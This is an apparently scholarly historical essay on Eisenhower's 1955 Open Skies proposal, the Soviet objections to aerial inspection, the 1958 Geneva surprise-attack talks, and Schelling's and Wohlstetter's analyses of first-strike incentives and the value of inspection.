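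The blueprints would have saved the photo interpreter much of this work by showing which forces were where. The information would also have stayed useful after the agreement ended. A government could have stopped the flights, but it could not have recovered the photographs already taken of its territory, and moving its airfields would have taken years.

American analysts later accepted that the Soviet worry was real. A top secret 1963 paper written for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, cited by Coe and Vaynman, gave military vulnerability as the main Soviet reason for resisting inspection. Access to Soviet territory might yield "additional target information" and so improve a counterforce strike, meaning an attack on the other side's weapons. The paper ranked the leadership's dislike of any foreign authority on Soviet soil second.

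Khrushchev was therefore right about what the photographs could do. "Espionage" fits less well, since a spy takes information without permission, and Eisenhower was asking for permission and offering the same access in return. But his government was also preparing to take the photographs without Soviet permission.

### Balloons and the U-2

Eisenhower had approved the U-2, a light, long-winged jet, in November 1954, eight months before he went to Geneva. It could carry a camera at about 21,000 meters, above the reach of Soviet fighters. Its test pilot made the first planned flight over a dry lake in Nevada on 4 August 1955, the day of Bulganin's speech. The Soviet government did not know about the U-2, but it knew about earlier intrusions. In May 1954, for instance, Soviet fighters hit an American RB-47 that was photographing airfields near Murmansk, but the plane escaped.

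The Air Force had a cheaper project called Genetrix. Between 10 January and 6 February 1956 it released 516 balloons from Western Europe and Turkey to drift on the winter winds across the Soviet Union and China. Each carried a camera, and the cover story was weather research. American aircraft were supposed to catch the cameras on the far side. They recovered 46, of which 34 had taken useful pictures. Soviet forces shot down or collected many of the other balloons. Moscow protested on 4 February and soon showed journalists the captured equipment, and Eisenhower stopped the project.

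Bulganin sent his third refusal of aerial photography while these balloons were drifting over his country, which is unlikely to have helped the American case.

A U-2 first crossed Soviet territory on 4 July 1956, photographing Leningrad, and another flew over Moscow the next day. The CIA had hoped that Soviet radar would not track the planes well enough to support a complaint. The radar did track them, although Soviet fighters could not climb high enough to reach them. Eisenhower suspended the flights after a Soviet protest on 10 July. He later allowed more, until Soviet forces shot down a U-2 in 1960.

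The secret U-2 program supports Khrushchev's suspicion that the Americans badly wanted pictures of his country, but it doesn't prove that Open Skies was a cover for getting them. Eisenhower expected to have the U-2 whether or not Moscow accepted his offer, so he had less need of a treaty to get the pictures than Khrushchev could have known. But the U-2 made only about two dozen flights deep into the Soviet Union in four years, and every one risked an incident. Open Skies would have allowed regular coverage, with support from Soviet airfields.

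### The bomber gap

The Soviets may also have refused because the photographs would have shown how few bombers they had. In July 1955, shortly before the summit, American attachés watched an air display near Moscow and counted 28 of the new M-4 bombers. By most accounts there were only 18, ten of which flew past, circled out of sight and came back with the other eight.

American analysts took the display as evidence of mass production and worked out how many bombers Soviet factories might build at that rate. By 1956 they were forecasting several hundred long-range bombers by the end of the decade, enough to overtake the United States. The public argument over this "bomber gap" led Congress to give the Air Force about $900 million more than Eisenhower had asked for. But the gap did not exist. U-2 flights in July 1956 photographed nine bomber bases without finding a single M-4, and in 1960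 the Soviet Union still had fewer than 200 long-range bombers.

Khrushchev's son Sergei recalled that his father thought the Americans might attack sooner if they discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. That fits the refusal of Open Skies well, though it is a family recollection from long afterward. Bloomfield and colleagues warned in 1965 that outsiders had only circumstantial evidence of what Soviet leaders wanted from arms control, because they could not interview the decision-makers. Weakness is also not the only possible explanation for the refusal, since a country with plenty of bombers would still have had good reason to hide where it kept them.

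If the Soviet government was hiding weakness, its secrecy also did it harm. Bulganin argued in February 1956 that photographs would lead generals to demand more airfields, but that same year American generals got money for more bombers because they had no photographs. Regular overflights would have exposed the bluff and might have calmed Congress. American planners would also have learned that a first strike had fewer aircraft to destroy. Soviet leaders had to weigh those two results, and it isn't obvious that they chose wrongly.

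### The least access and the most

They faced what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency–security trade-off. The access that proves a government is keeping an agreement may also reveal secrets that its rival can use against it. A deal is therefore possible only if there is a level of access that lets the inspecting side catch cheating reliably but does not reveal so much that the inspecting side would do better by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement.

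Coe and Vaynman work this out with a model in which one state might secretly arm and another watches it. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, their condition for deterring secret cheating is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here τ is the chance that inspectors catch an attempt to arm before it succeeds, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in any one period. S is the surplus that the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war and can share. G is what the cheater gains from success, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected profit.

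Suppose, using invented numbers, that λ is 0.1, S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. The right side is then 9 and the left side is 2 + 18τ, so inspectors need at least a 39 per cent chance of catching the cheat. If the inspected state can safely allow enough access for a 60 per cent chance, the two states can agree on any level of access that gives a chance between 39 and 60 per cent. If it can safely allow only enough for 30 per cent, no level of access is acceptable to both.

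The safe maximum depends on what else inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman compare a state where the press is free and civilian firms run the relevant sites with one where the government controls the news and the army runs the sites. The same inspection hurts the second state more, because it reveals more that outsiders did not already know. When Coe and Vaynman extend their model so that both states can arm, they show that a trade-off too severe for either one is enough to prevent a deal. Eisenhower's belief that his own country had nothing to lose therefore did not matter much in 1955.

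Open Skies fits the model loosely, because it put no limits on weapons. Each side wanted to rule out that the other was preparing a surprise attack. To see whether bombers were preparing to leave, an observer had to look at their bases, which were also the first things an attacker would want to destroy. The Soviet government therefore couldn't provide evidence that it wasn't preparing an attack without also revealing targets.

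This also explains how Khrushchev could object that the photographs revealed too much while Bulganin objected that the country was large enough to hide anything. The two complaints are compatible because cameras can easily find runways but not bombs stored indoors. The plan could therefore expose Soviet forces to attack and still fail to show whether anybody had disarmed.

The model also partly supports the complaint about reductions. Much of the surplus in an arms control deal comes from having fewer weapons, which saves both sides money and reduces the danger they face. Open Skies promised some relief from fear, but both governments would have gone on paying for their bombers. A deal that offers less needs more access to hold. If S falls from 20 to 10 in the example above, the inspectors need an 89 per cent chance of catching a cheat, up from 39 per cent.

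In a 1959 disarmament proposal to the United Nations, quoted by Coe and Vaynman, Soviet diplomats admitted that inspectors needed access to military sites, but warned that others might use the information against a country that had not finished disarming. They proposed increasing inspection as disarmament advanced. Molotov's offer to consider photography at the concluding stage follows the same logic, since a country with few weapons left has fewer targets to reveal. But the Americans would have had to disarm before they could see whether the Soviet Union was disarming too.

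That same year Moscow accepted on-site inspection in the Antarctic Treaty, where inspectors would be nowhere near Soviet military secrets. Coe and Vaynman reasonably take this as a sign that the Soviet government did not oppose inspection on principle. But their direct evidence on Open Skies is thin. They rely on Moscow's public claim that the flights would be used for spying, and a government that simply disliked foreign inspection could have made the same claim.

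### Why easy monitoring did not save the plan

McDonnell reaches a similar answer by comparing Open Skies with two other American attempts at nuclear cooperation, the test moratorium of 1958–61 and the agreement on nuclear sharing that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He concludes that rivals are more likely to cooperate when neither expects to gain an advantage over the other, when leaders are thinking years ahead, and when cheating is hard to hide. Open Skies did well only on the third condition, since the Americans stood to learn more than the Russians and both sides wanted to win over public opinion quickly.

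The point about advantage is convincing. McDonnell says that the Americans would have used the information for nuclear targeting, and that leaving out the NATO allies was a serious problem for Moscow. The October offer dealt with the allies, at least on paper, but it could not stop the Americans from using the information for targeting.

McDonnell's argument about short time horizons is harder to test. Even if the public surprise hurt Eisenhower's chances, as he believes, Khrushchev objected at the buffet to what the aircraft would photograph, and a quiet approach would not have changed that. Nobody really tried a quiet approach afterward, either: the White House released Eisenhower's October letter the day after he dated it. McDonnell also chose his three factors from a list of seven because they matched the outcomes of his three cases, so those cases cannot be an independent test of them.

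### Eisenhower's offer to accept both plans

The best American reply to the charge of espionage was that the United States would accept Soviet inspection too. When Khrushchev asked Eisenhower at the buffet to adopt the Soviet inspection plan of 10 May, the president said he would if the Soviet Union accepted his. Eisenhower told the National Security Council that Khrushchev made no reply and "ran out". Eisenhower repeated the offer in his October letter.

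The offer was fair in that each side would have had to accept something it had not proposed. Soviet officials could hardly call foreign inspectors intolerable when their own plan would have put inspectors at Soviet airfields. Khrushchev did not use the offer to find out whether Eisenhower was serious.

But Eisenhower was giving up less than he appeared to be. He had told Khrushchev that the control posts were impractical because they needed so many inspectors. The posts would also have shown Soviet inspectors little that they could not learn from a public road, while putting Americans on the ground in a closed country. They would have tilted an exchange that already favored the United States somewhat further in its favor. Moscow had judged the posts safe for itself because it could choose locations that protected its secrets, but an aircraft flying over the whole country could photograph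 what lay beyond the railway junctions.

The offer also separated the posts from the reductions that the Soviet plan paired with them. Eisenhower gave his fuller answer in *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin* in March 1956, and promised to keep studying whether the two governments could take useful new steps. He said disarmament should mainly limit armaments, which were easier to supervise than troop numbers. He still had no way to let the Americans see the Soviet bomber bases without also helping them target those bases.

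## Could aerial inspection have prevented a surprise attack?

Whether Open Skies could have prevented a surprise attack, with or without the Soviet control posts, depended largely on timing. The threatened side had to learn of the preparations early enough to respond effectively.

### What observers could have caught

A large bomber attack in the mid-1950s required preparations that aerial photographs could have shown. Soviet planners had good reason to move their bombers to Arctic airfields before attacking the United States. Most American bombers were medium-range B-47s, which needed overseas bases or aerial refueling from tankers. A photo interpreter could have reported that the number of planes beside an Arctic runway had risen from, say, six to sixty in three days, or that the tankers had left their home base.

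The control posts were better suited to a slower war, fought on land. In Geneva, Khrushchev told Eisenhower that they were meant to reveal any forward movement of forces. According to the State Department, Eisenhower concluded that the Russians were preoccupied with land warfare. Inspectors counting trains would probably have noticed an army assembling to invade West Germany. Inspectors at airfields could also have worked through cloud and darkness, when cameras were of little use, and could have telephoned their reports at once unless the host country cut the line.

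The two governments never settled how often the planes would fly. A rough calculation shows the size of the job. Take a single camera that produces pictures at a scale of 1:20,000 on film 23 centimeters wide. Each picture covers a strip 4.6 kilometers across, so a plane that flies 5,000 kilometers over Soviet territory photographs:

4.6 km × 5,000 km = 23,000 square kilometers.

The Soviet Union covered about 22.4 million square kilometers. Photographing all of it once would have taken nearly 1,000 flights, even in perfect weather and with no overlap between strips. Planes with several cameras would have needed fewer flights. Once the crews had found the bomber bases, they could have concentrated on photographing them.

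After each flight, interpreters had to examine the film. In the Second World War, British interpreters reported urgent findings within a few hours of a plane's landing and gave a fuller account within a day, while detailed studies took much longer. An attacker could try to use that delay. Suppose, to take invented figures, a plane photographs each bomber base every 24 hours and the interpreters report 6 hours after it passes. The attacker waits for the plane to leave, spends 12 hours fueling and loading, and launches bombers that need 10 hours to reach their targets. The bombs fall 22 hours after the plane passed, 2 hours before the next plane is due and 8 hours before the next report. If a plane came every 6 hours, it would photograph the preparations at hour 6 and the report would arrive at hour 12, just as the bombers were taking off, leaving 10 hours to respond.

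Turning the inspection plane away would itself cause alarm, but an attacker could wait for a week of thick cloud to hide his preparations.

### Dulles and LeMay disagree

On 28 July 1955 Dulles told the National Security Council that no state would start a nuclear war unless it was certain it would survive retaliation. According to the State Department, he concluded that the president's plan could prevent nuclear war by making a surprise attack impossible. Two months later LeMay, whose bombers would have carried out an American attack, said he could surprise the Soviet Union "no matter how much overflight was going on". *U.S. Arms Control Policy under Eisenhower* takes this remark from the record of a telephone call on 30 September, so it is secondhand, and it comes without LeMay's reasons.

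LeMay probably had two reasons for discounting the value of overflights. The Strategic Air Command trained constantly, so a Soviet photo interpreter who saw crews loading and launching bombers every week would have had trouble telling an exercise from preparations for a real attack. LeMay also had a motive for playing down what overflights could reveal, since he would not have wanted Soviet cameras above his bases.

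Dulles's argument depends on the word "certain". Even if LeMay was right that an attack would probably achieve surprise, Dulles could still be right that "probably" was not good enough. A government with a 90 per cent chance of avoiding detection would be taking a one-in-ten risk of losing its cities. That risk might well deter a government that could safely do nothing, but it would be less likely to deter one that already expected to be attacked. In either case, "impossible" was too strong a word.

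### From ten hours to thirty minutes

Missiles soon made the timing far worse. On 2 July 1958 the Soviet government proposed a conference of experts on the technical side of surprise attack. The next day Dulles, in *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Killian*, asked for a review of the inspection schemes the United States had proposed, and of any other measures that might reduce the risk of surprise attack or accidental war. Killian, whose panel had studied the subject in 1955, was now Eisenhower's science adviser.

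A bomber flying 8,000 kilometers at 800 kilometers an hour takes 10 hours to arrive. In *Letter From Killian to John Foster Dulles*, Killian wrote that American radar was designed to give a few hours' warning of approaching aircraft, and that aerial inspection or observers inside the Soviet Union might extend this greatly. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) covers a similar distance in about 30 minutes, and an intermediate-range missile fired from closer takes about 15. Killian concluded that even unlimited aerial surveillance, used alone, could give no more warning than the missile's flight time. Getting the full 30 minutes of warning of an ICBM would require an observer to see the launch and report it instantly. If a camera plane's film took six hours to read, the missile would land before anyone saw the pictures.

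To get more warning, observers would have to recognize preparations, such as crews fueling missiles or moving bombers to forward bases. Killian pointed out that such acts could show that a country had raised its readiness but not that it intended to attack, since a frightened government might do the same things. He thought agreed limits might solve this problem. If both governments had promised to keep bombers away from certain Arctic airfields, for example, sending bombers there would be a violation and much harder to pass off as routine.

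Eisenhower's advisers still considered bombers a threat. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records the view, expressed at a White House meeting that summer, that aircraft would remain the greatest threat for several years. But any agreement would also take years to negotiate and put into effect. The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958), which took over the study, thought inspectors could start work in late 1960 at the earliest.

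The chemist George Kistiakowsky chaired the group, whose seven members included LeMay and Richard Bissell, who ran the U-2 program for the CIA. Their report of 15 August relied heavily on a technical panel, which found that agreements for observation and reporting alone gave "very inadequate protection" against a massive surprise attack, particularly by missiles. The panel thought that even a little observation had some value, but that unlimited inspection would not be decisive.

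The panel saw more use for inspection in preventing an accidental war. If a nuclear bomb went off and nobody knew whose it was, a government that could check on its rival's forces would be less likely to launch everything it had. Inspectors might also warn of a local or conventional attack. The working group pointed out further dangers, including a false sense of security that might lead the United States or its allies to neglect their defenses.

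The group thought limits on forces were more promising, which would aim to reduce what an attacker could gain and would depend less on detecting an attack in time. But it found them hard to design. Limits on bombers alone would put the United States at a disadvantage. Rules that slowed the firing of missiles would be very complicated to monitor and would favor whoever broke them. Limits on the number of missiles looked better, but inspectors could check them adequately only with unrestricted access from the ground and the air, which the Soviet government had been refusing since 1955.

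### The Geneva Conference of Experts

In September American officials argued over whether their delegates should discuss limits on forces. Minshull (1958), in *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian*, called this the major question for a coming meeting between Killian, Dulles and the secretary of defense. According to *Arms Control and Disarmament*, in the State Department's documentary series Foreign Relations of the United States, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the readiness, disposition and level of forces out of the talks. The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack had warned that talks confined to inspection were unlikely to deal effectively with the threat, but the delegation still went to Geneva to discuss inspection.

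The conference opened on 10 November 1958. The Western experts came from the United States, Britain, France, Canada and Italy, and the Eastern experts came from the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Albania. William Foster, a former deputy secretary of defense, led the Americans. Vasily Kuznetsov, a deputy foreign minister, led a Soviet delegation that included three generals.

According to Moscow radio's reports of the opening session, collected with TASS's *USSR Note on Surprise Attack Conference* (1958), Foster kept to technical questions and spoke of "reducing" the danger of surprise attack, while the Soviet delegates spoke of "preventing" it. Kuznetsov argued that no safeguard would be reliable unless governments also banned and destroyed nuclear weapons, closed their foreign bases and cut their conventional forces.

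The Soviet government offered some inspection alongside disarmament. It proposed control posts, as before, and aerial photography of Europe to a depth of 800 kilometers on either side of the line between the two alliances. Measured from the border between the two German states, that zone would have stretched west roughly as far as London but east only to about the Soviet frontier. A second zone would have covered part of the Soviet Far East and a corresponding part of the United States. Killian had already explained that an ICBM could reach the United States from anywhere in the Soviet Union, so the Soviets could avoid inspection by placing it outside such zones.

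The Soviets also complained in broadcasts about American bombers that flew toward the Soviet Union carrying nuclear weapons, arguing that a reckless pilot or a technical fault might start a war. The worry was reasonable, and Killian had told Dulles to expect it. But any answer would have involved limits on the number of bombers in the air or on their routes, which the Joint Chiefs did not want to negotiate.

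The delegates never agreed on an agenda, and they adjourned on 18 December without setting a date to meet again. The N.Z. Press Association's *Conference at Geneva* reported Kuznetsov's charge that the West had turned the talks "into a means of preparing a surprise attack". He said the Western governments wanted control posts on Soviet soil to gather military information. *Summary of Print Volume III*, in the State Department's Foreign Relations of the United States, credits the conference with significant technical progress but says that the Soviet side resisted inspection of its military sites.

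The American specialists had privately agreed with the Soviets that inspection had to come with limits on weapons. But they did not accept Kuznetsov's list of limits, which would have stripped the United States of its overseas bases and its nuclear deterrent. Still, the conference might have had something to negotiate if Foster had been free to discuss limits such as a ceiling on missiles.

Kistiakowsky, who had been a delegate, came home more worried about inspection. The *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, in Foreign Relations of the United States, records that he told Eisenhower the system would reveal American deployments, readiness and the protection of the striking forces. He said this would give the Soviet Union a great advantage if the system then failed to give warning. He now wanted inspection to verify agreed limits, because checking a missile quota did not require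 a report within minutes.

Eisenhower replied that he had proposed aerial inspection in 1955, when the means of delivery were aircraft, and had otherwise never been "wedded to the concept". But he did not give it up entirely. He said that a Soviet government that wanted to profit from a massive attack would have to prepare forces to move into the devastated areas, and those forces would be visible. That seems optimistic, because an attacker who wanted only to destroy the American bombers before they could destroy him would not need an occupying army.

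The CIA's review, *Participation in Geneva Surprise Attack Discussions*, reported considerable uncertainty about how reliably aerial search could find the various types of missile launching site, and recommended testing it on real sites.

### Striking out of fear

A government may also attack because it fears that it is about to be attacked, and faster reporting would not have solved that problem. *Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1980), a chapter that began as a 1958 paper for the RAND Corporation, gives the example of a householder who meets an armed burglar downstairs. Even if neither man wants to shoot, each may shoot first because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defense.

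The economist Thomas Schelling asked whether rational governments could end up at war because each feared the other's fear of attack. In his model, each side has a known chance of attacking without good reason, such as through madness or a mistake. These small dangers do not multiply as each side worries about the other's worries. If the chance is below a certain threshold for both sides, both can see that waiting is better, and they wait. If it rises above the threshold for either side, both attack.

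An example with invented numbers shows where such a threshold comes from. The table gives the results for one government, which must choose whether to wait or strike without knowing what the other will do. Every outcome except peace is a loss.

| | The other side waits | The other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0 | −100 |
| **Strike** | −50 | −75 |

Striking first costs 50 even when it works, because some of the enemy's bombers will survive and retaliate. Being struck first is the worst result. Let p be the chance that the other side strikes. The expected results are then:

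Waiting: −100p

Striking: −50(1 − p) − 75p = −50 − 25p

Striking is the better choice when −50 − 25p is greater than −100p, which means p is more than 2/3. A government that puts the danger at 60 per cent will still wait, though it is very frightened.

Suppose the two governments adopt aerial inspection. The photographs show each side where the other keeps its bombers, so a first strike destroys more of them and the striker loses 20 instead of 50. The expected result of striking is now −20 − 55p, and striking is better than waiting once p exceeds 4/9, or about 44 per cent. If the photographs also lower the government's estimate of the danger from 60 per cent to 50, it should strike even though it has less to fear than before. If they had lowered the estimate to 30 per cent, it would still wait.

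Inspection could therefore make an attack either less or more likely, depending on whether it reduced fear by more than it lowered the threshold for attacking. In 1955 nobody could have known which effect would be larger. Because the Soviet Union had so few bombers to destroy, inspection could have lowered the threshold considerably.

In "Surprise Attack and Disarmament", a companion chapter, Schelling describes a case in which Soviet ignorance was safer. Hurricane winds once immobilized a very large part of the American fleet of B-36 bombers. The Soviet Union could know that such things might happen without much harm, but inspectors who confirmed that it had happened, and that the planes would stay grounded for several days, would have shown their government a good time to attack.

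Schelling also worked out a version of his model in which fear does feed on itself. In this version, both governments have warning systems that make mistakes. A nervous commander may mistake seagulls for bombers and start a war, while a cautious one may miss a real attack. As a government becomes more afraid, it orders its commanders to act on weaker evidence, which increases the chance of a false alarm. The other side then has more to fear and does the same. Both would be better off if they agreed to wait for stronger evidence, but neither could check that the other was doing so. Aerial photographs can show a radar station, but they can't show how long its officers have been ordered to wait before acting on a warning.

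Good information could also interrupt this process. Schelling quoted the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, who imagined Soviet bombers heading for the United States because meteors had appeared on a radar screen. The Soviet and American air fleets would notice each other over the Arctic, and each side would conclude that a real attack had begun. In such a crisis, both governments would want to prove that they were not attacking. Schelling therefore distinguished between catching a government that is hiding something and helping an innocent one prove its innocence. Inspectors who might well miss a planned attack could still help an innocent government if they were already in place and had a reliable way to report. He suggested giving any inspection system more people and equipment than its ordinary work required, so that it could provide this help.

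By the late 1950s he thought photographs of force movements were obsolete for warning of an attack. Inspectors would have to report suspicious activity within a few hours, and eventually within a few minutes, without raising too many false alarms. Even a true warning would leave a government with an awkward decision. It could put more bombers in the air, but they would have to land when the crews tired and the fuel ran low. If the enemy waited for that, the government would be under pressure to strike before the bombers had to land.

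### Forces that could survive a first strike

Schelling's preferred remedy was to take away the advantage of striking first. Suppose both sides protect their bombers and missiles so well that an attacker can destroy hardly any of them. Each side then loses 100 in a war, whoever starts it. The expected loss is 100 from striking and 100p from waiting, where p is the probability that the other side attacks. Waiting is better for any p below 1, so even a government that thinks an attack is very likely has no reason to strike first. It can also treat an uncertain alarm as false until it knows more.

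The mathematician Albert Wohlstetter, who had advised the American delegation in Geneva, thought the United States was a long way from having such a force. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), he attacked the common belief that a handful of hydrogen bombs was enough to deter anybody. One journalist had written that only a madman would attack a country that had ten bombs and ten old bombers, even if he had ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten bombers were in separate, very strong shelters, the chance of one surviving such an attack was around one in a million.

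Wohlstetter argued that to deter an attack, a country needed weapons that could strike back after a first blow. They had to be affordable, safe to operate in peacetime and able to survive that blow. Someone also had to survive to give the order, and the weapons then had to reach enemy territory, get through its defenses and destroy their targets. He found that the Strategic Air Command's bombers had averaged 31 hours of flying a month, or about 4 per cent of the time, and that some of those planes carried no bombs. Many people had believed that a third of the command was in the air at any time.

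He also disagreed with those who thought uncertainty would be enough to deter an attacker, because the attacker could study the defender for years and choose his moment. This counts against Dulles's argument of July 1955, which relied on the attacker being unable to feel sure.

Schelling showed that protecting weapons could require a different policy from reducing them. In his example, a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground. If the country starts with 200, the enemy must fire about 200 to bring it down to 100. If it starts with 400, the enemy must fire two at each, or 800. If it starts with 800, the enemy must fire three at each, or 2,400. Cheating also becomes harder as the numbers grow, because a few dozen hidden missiles make less difference. Schelling did not offer this as a general case for an arms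 race, but it meant that a treaty allowing very few missiles might be more dangerous than one allowing many.

Schelling took one objection to protected forces seriously. American allies relied on the threat that the United States would use its bombers if the Soviet Union invaded them. If neither side could disarm the other, carrying out that threat might look suicidal, and Soviet leaders might stop believing it. Schelling answered that a threat of limited retaliation would become more believable, because carrying it out would be less likely to set off an all-out exchange. He admitted that limited strikes by both sides might still end in total destruction, so his answer is only partly reassuring. It would also have been hard for American commanders to accept, because their war plans depended on destroying the Soviet bombers at the start.

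Protecting weapons from attack was also hard to reconcile with Open Skies. Concrete shelters might still work under inspection, because an enemy who knew where they were would have to break them open. But Schelling expected missiles to become accurate enough to destroy anything whose position the enemy knew, after which the best protection would be to move and hide the weapons. The first American submarine armed with Polaris nuclear missiles went on patrol in November 1960. Kistiakowsky had told Eisenhower that nobody saw a way to monitor such submarines, which he considered a defect in any inspection system. Schelling thought the difficulty of monitoring them might be a good reason to want both sides to have them.

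## Did Open Skies turn the talks away from eliminating weapons?

When the Subcommittee met again at the end of August 1955, the American delegates would no longer defend the disarmament plan they had supported that spring. Over the next two years, the negotiators spent much of their time on what each side might inspect or photograph. Open Skies alone does not explain this shift, because officials in Washington and Moscow had begun to lose faith in the old plan before Eisenhower made the proposal. The Americans also had a reason for abandoning the plan that had little to do with aerial inspection.

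### Inspection moves to the front

On 6 September Stassen announced that the United States was placing a reservation on every disarmament position it had taken before the summit. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, thought this clumsy and damaging. His *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)* listed the main positions affected: cuts in conventional forces, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, reductions in their number, and the order of the stages. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in October 1956 that Stassen had dwelt on Open Skies until he began to sound like a broken record. His delegation called aerial inspection the gateway to disarmament but could not say what would follow it, because the Pentagon, the State Department and Stassen's own office had not agreed on that.

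On 16 December the General Assembly voted 56 to 7, with only the Soviet bloc against, for a resolution that the four Western members of the Subcommittee had proposed. The Assembly urged governments to keep seeking a comprehensive disarmament plan, but to give priority, as initial steps, to early agreement on Open Skies and the Soviet control posts, and to whatever disarmament they could already carry out with adequate safeguards.

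Some delegates objected to this order. At the United Nations' *First Committee, 811th (Closing) Meeting* (1955), a speaker defending the Soviet amendments complained that the draft put the disarmament convention "in the background". Four days earlier, the Yugoslav delegate had said that newer proposals with a different approach had superseded the year's progress on a staged plan. India wanted the Assembly to give inspection and disarmament "equal" priority, but the sponsors left the word out. The committee also voted 33 to 15 against an Indian proposal to begin drafting a disarmament convention without delay.

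Open Skies had less support than the vote of 56 to 7 suggests. The United Nations' *Report of the First Committee* (1955) gives the votes on each paragraph. The call for a comprehensive plan passed by 57 to none, and the priority for Open Skies and the control posts by 53 to 5. Lodge told Stassen that the president's plan would not have won so large a majority on its merits alone. The sponsors had mentioned ideas from Britain, France, India and the Soviet Union. Eisenhower had also let them link his plan to some limited disarmament, which answered the Soviet charge that the Americans wanted only inspection. Most governments seem to have wanted both inspection and disarmament.

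### From a test strip to inspection zones

Lodge also warned Stassen that his latest plan might need 20,000 to 30,000 ground observers, far more than Lodge had expected when he defended the idea in New York. In March 1956 the Americans proposed a much smaller trial of inspection, in which each country would open a strip 300 miles long and 100 miles wide. The strip would cover about 78,000 square kilometers, roughly a third of one per cent of the Soviet Union. On 3 April they added a plan for the first phase of a disarmament program, which included limits on conventional arms, safeguards against surprise attack, including Open Skies, and monitored limits on nuclear testing. The Soviet government accepted none of these proposals.

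The Soviet plan of 27 March went further in separating nuclear from conventional disarmament. It provided for large conventional cuts but no ban on nuclear weapons. Governments could stop testing hydrogen bombs, keep atomic weapons away from troops in Germany, and reduce their military budgets by up to 15 per cent, whether or not they agreed on the conventional cuts. When Western delegates protested that the plan left out nuclear reductions, Andrei Gromyko, then the Soviet delegate, answered that linking the two kinds of disarmament had been a serious obstacle to agreement. According to Clemens and Griffiths, he added that Britain and France were contradicting their own leaders, who had supported partial measures at the Geneva summit. Gromyko may only have been trying to win the argument, but he used the summit to justify leaving nuclear weapons out, which is good evidence that it affected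 the talks.

In July, Jules Moch of France said publicly that aerial inspection was sometimes convenient and sometimes of slight value. Lodge then presented aerial inspection as an "integral part" of disarmament and stopped insisting that it come first.

Bulganin made his own concession on 17 November 1956, during the crises over Hungary and Suez. For the first time, he named an area in which Moscow would permit aerial photography. The area was a belt of Europe that included little Soviet territory, and Soviet experts offered it again in 1958. Bulganin did not say when the flights would begin, and he tied them to a two-year program that would have abolished nuclear weapons and foreign bases.

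The Americans replied in April 1957 by proposing a European zone farther east and another covering parts of Siberia, Alaska and Canada. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 324th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), Stassen said that studies of a surprise nuclear attack had shown where inspection would serve American interests. On 30 April the Soviet government accepted both zones in principle but proposed different boundaries.

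Stassen, in *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation*, complained to his Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, that the new Pacific zone would open 77 per cent of the United States to inspection and only 32 per cent of the Soviet Union. The percentages make the offer look more lopsided than it was. Counting Alaska, the two areas were about the same size:

Soviet Union: 0.32 × 22.4 million = 7.2 million square kilometers

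United States: 0.77 × 9.4 million = 7.2 million square kilometers

Stassen's better argument was that the American part included nuclear test sites, a major atomic plant and many large air bases, whereas the Soviet part was relatively undeveloped. Soviet diplomats said informally that they would negotiate over the boundaries, less than two years after Moscow had rejected aerial photography as espionage.

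The Americans' aims had also changed. At a meeting in Washington on 20 April 1957, Stassen said that the London talks could advance four aims that Dulles had set. These were to stop the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, reduce the danger of a surprise attack, begin opening up the Soviet Union, and prepare for talks on the main political disputes. They did not include eliminating nuclear weapons. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, April 20, 1957* (1957) shows that Stassen thought the Soviets would also set elimination aside to get a limited first agreement. Dulles doubted that the two sides would agree on a second stage of cuts "in our lifetime".

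Stassen gave Zorin his memorandum at the end of May. The United States would stop testing for ten months if the Soviet Union agreed to end the production of fissile material for weapons in 1959, but would not renounce the use of nuclear weapons. Stassen had not cleared the paper with the allies, and the resulting row in London, Bonn and Washington badly weakened him. In August the Western governments tied their proposals into a single package, so that none could take effect unless Moscow accepted them all. Zorin responded on 27 August with a 90-minute attack, accusing the Americans of designing their inspection proposals to help prepare an aggressive war. The Soviet government then refused to take further part in the Subcommittee.

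The idea of a European zone outlasted the talks. General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander in Europe, backed what is usually called the Norstad plan, in which ground inspectors, radar and aircraft would watch forces on both sides of the line dividing Germany. The plan was meant to give warning of an attack and would have left nuclear weapons where they were. Many West Germans disliked any special zone centered on their country because it might help make the division of Germany permanent. Stassen had seen this problem in 1957 and avoided measuring his European zone from the dividing line.

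### What had changed before the summit

Much of the shift away from eliminating weapons might have happened without Eisenhower's speech. In May 1955 Stassen had already advised the National Security Council to stop proposing the elimination of nuclear weapons, and Eisenhower had agreed that a ban offered little protection. According to the State Department, Stassen wanted a new policy ready in case of a summit, but in July his plan was still only a recommendation.

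In their plan of 10 May, the Soviets had already proposed the control posts and a ban on nuclear tests, and had admitted that inspectors could not rule out secret bombs. Clemens and Griffiths trace Moscow's interest in partial measures to this plan. Khrushchev told the General Assembly in 1959 that the plan had outlined "a specific scheme for partial measures". He may have been making Soviet policy look more consistent than it was, but Soviet delegates did propose the posts ten weeks before they heard of Open Skies.

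The American reservation also had a simpler cause. When the United States first proposed the ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million men in 1952, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, American officials expected the Communists to refuse, which would let the United States support disarmament without disarming. In May 1955 the Soviet government agreed to the ceilings. Keeping the bargain would have meant abandoning or severely thinning out the overseas bases while Germany was still divided. The magazine wrote for supporters of the Air Force, who cared a great deal about those bases, but the later American proposals support its account, since they had raised the ceiling to 2.5 million by March 1956. Stassen could talk about Open Skies, which was popular, while his government backed away from the ceilings it had first proposed.

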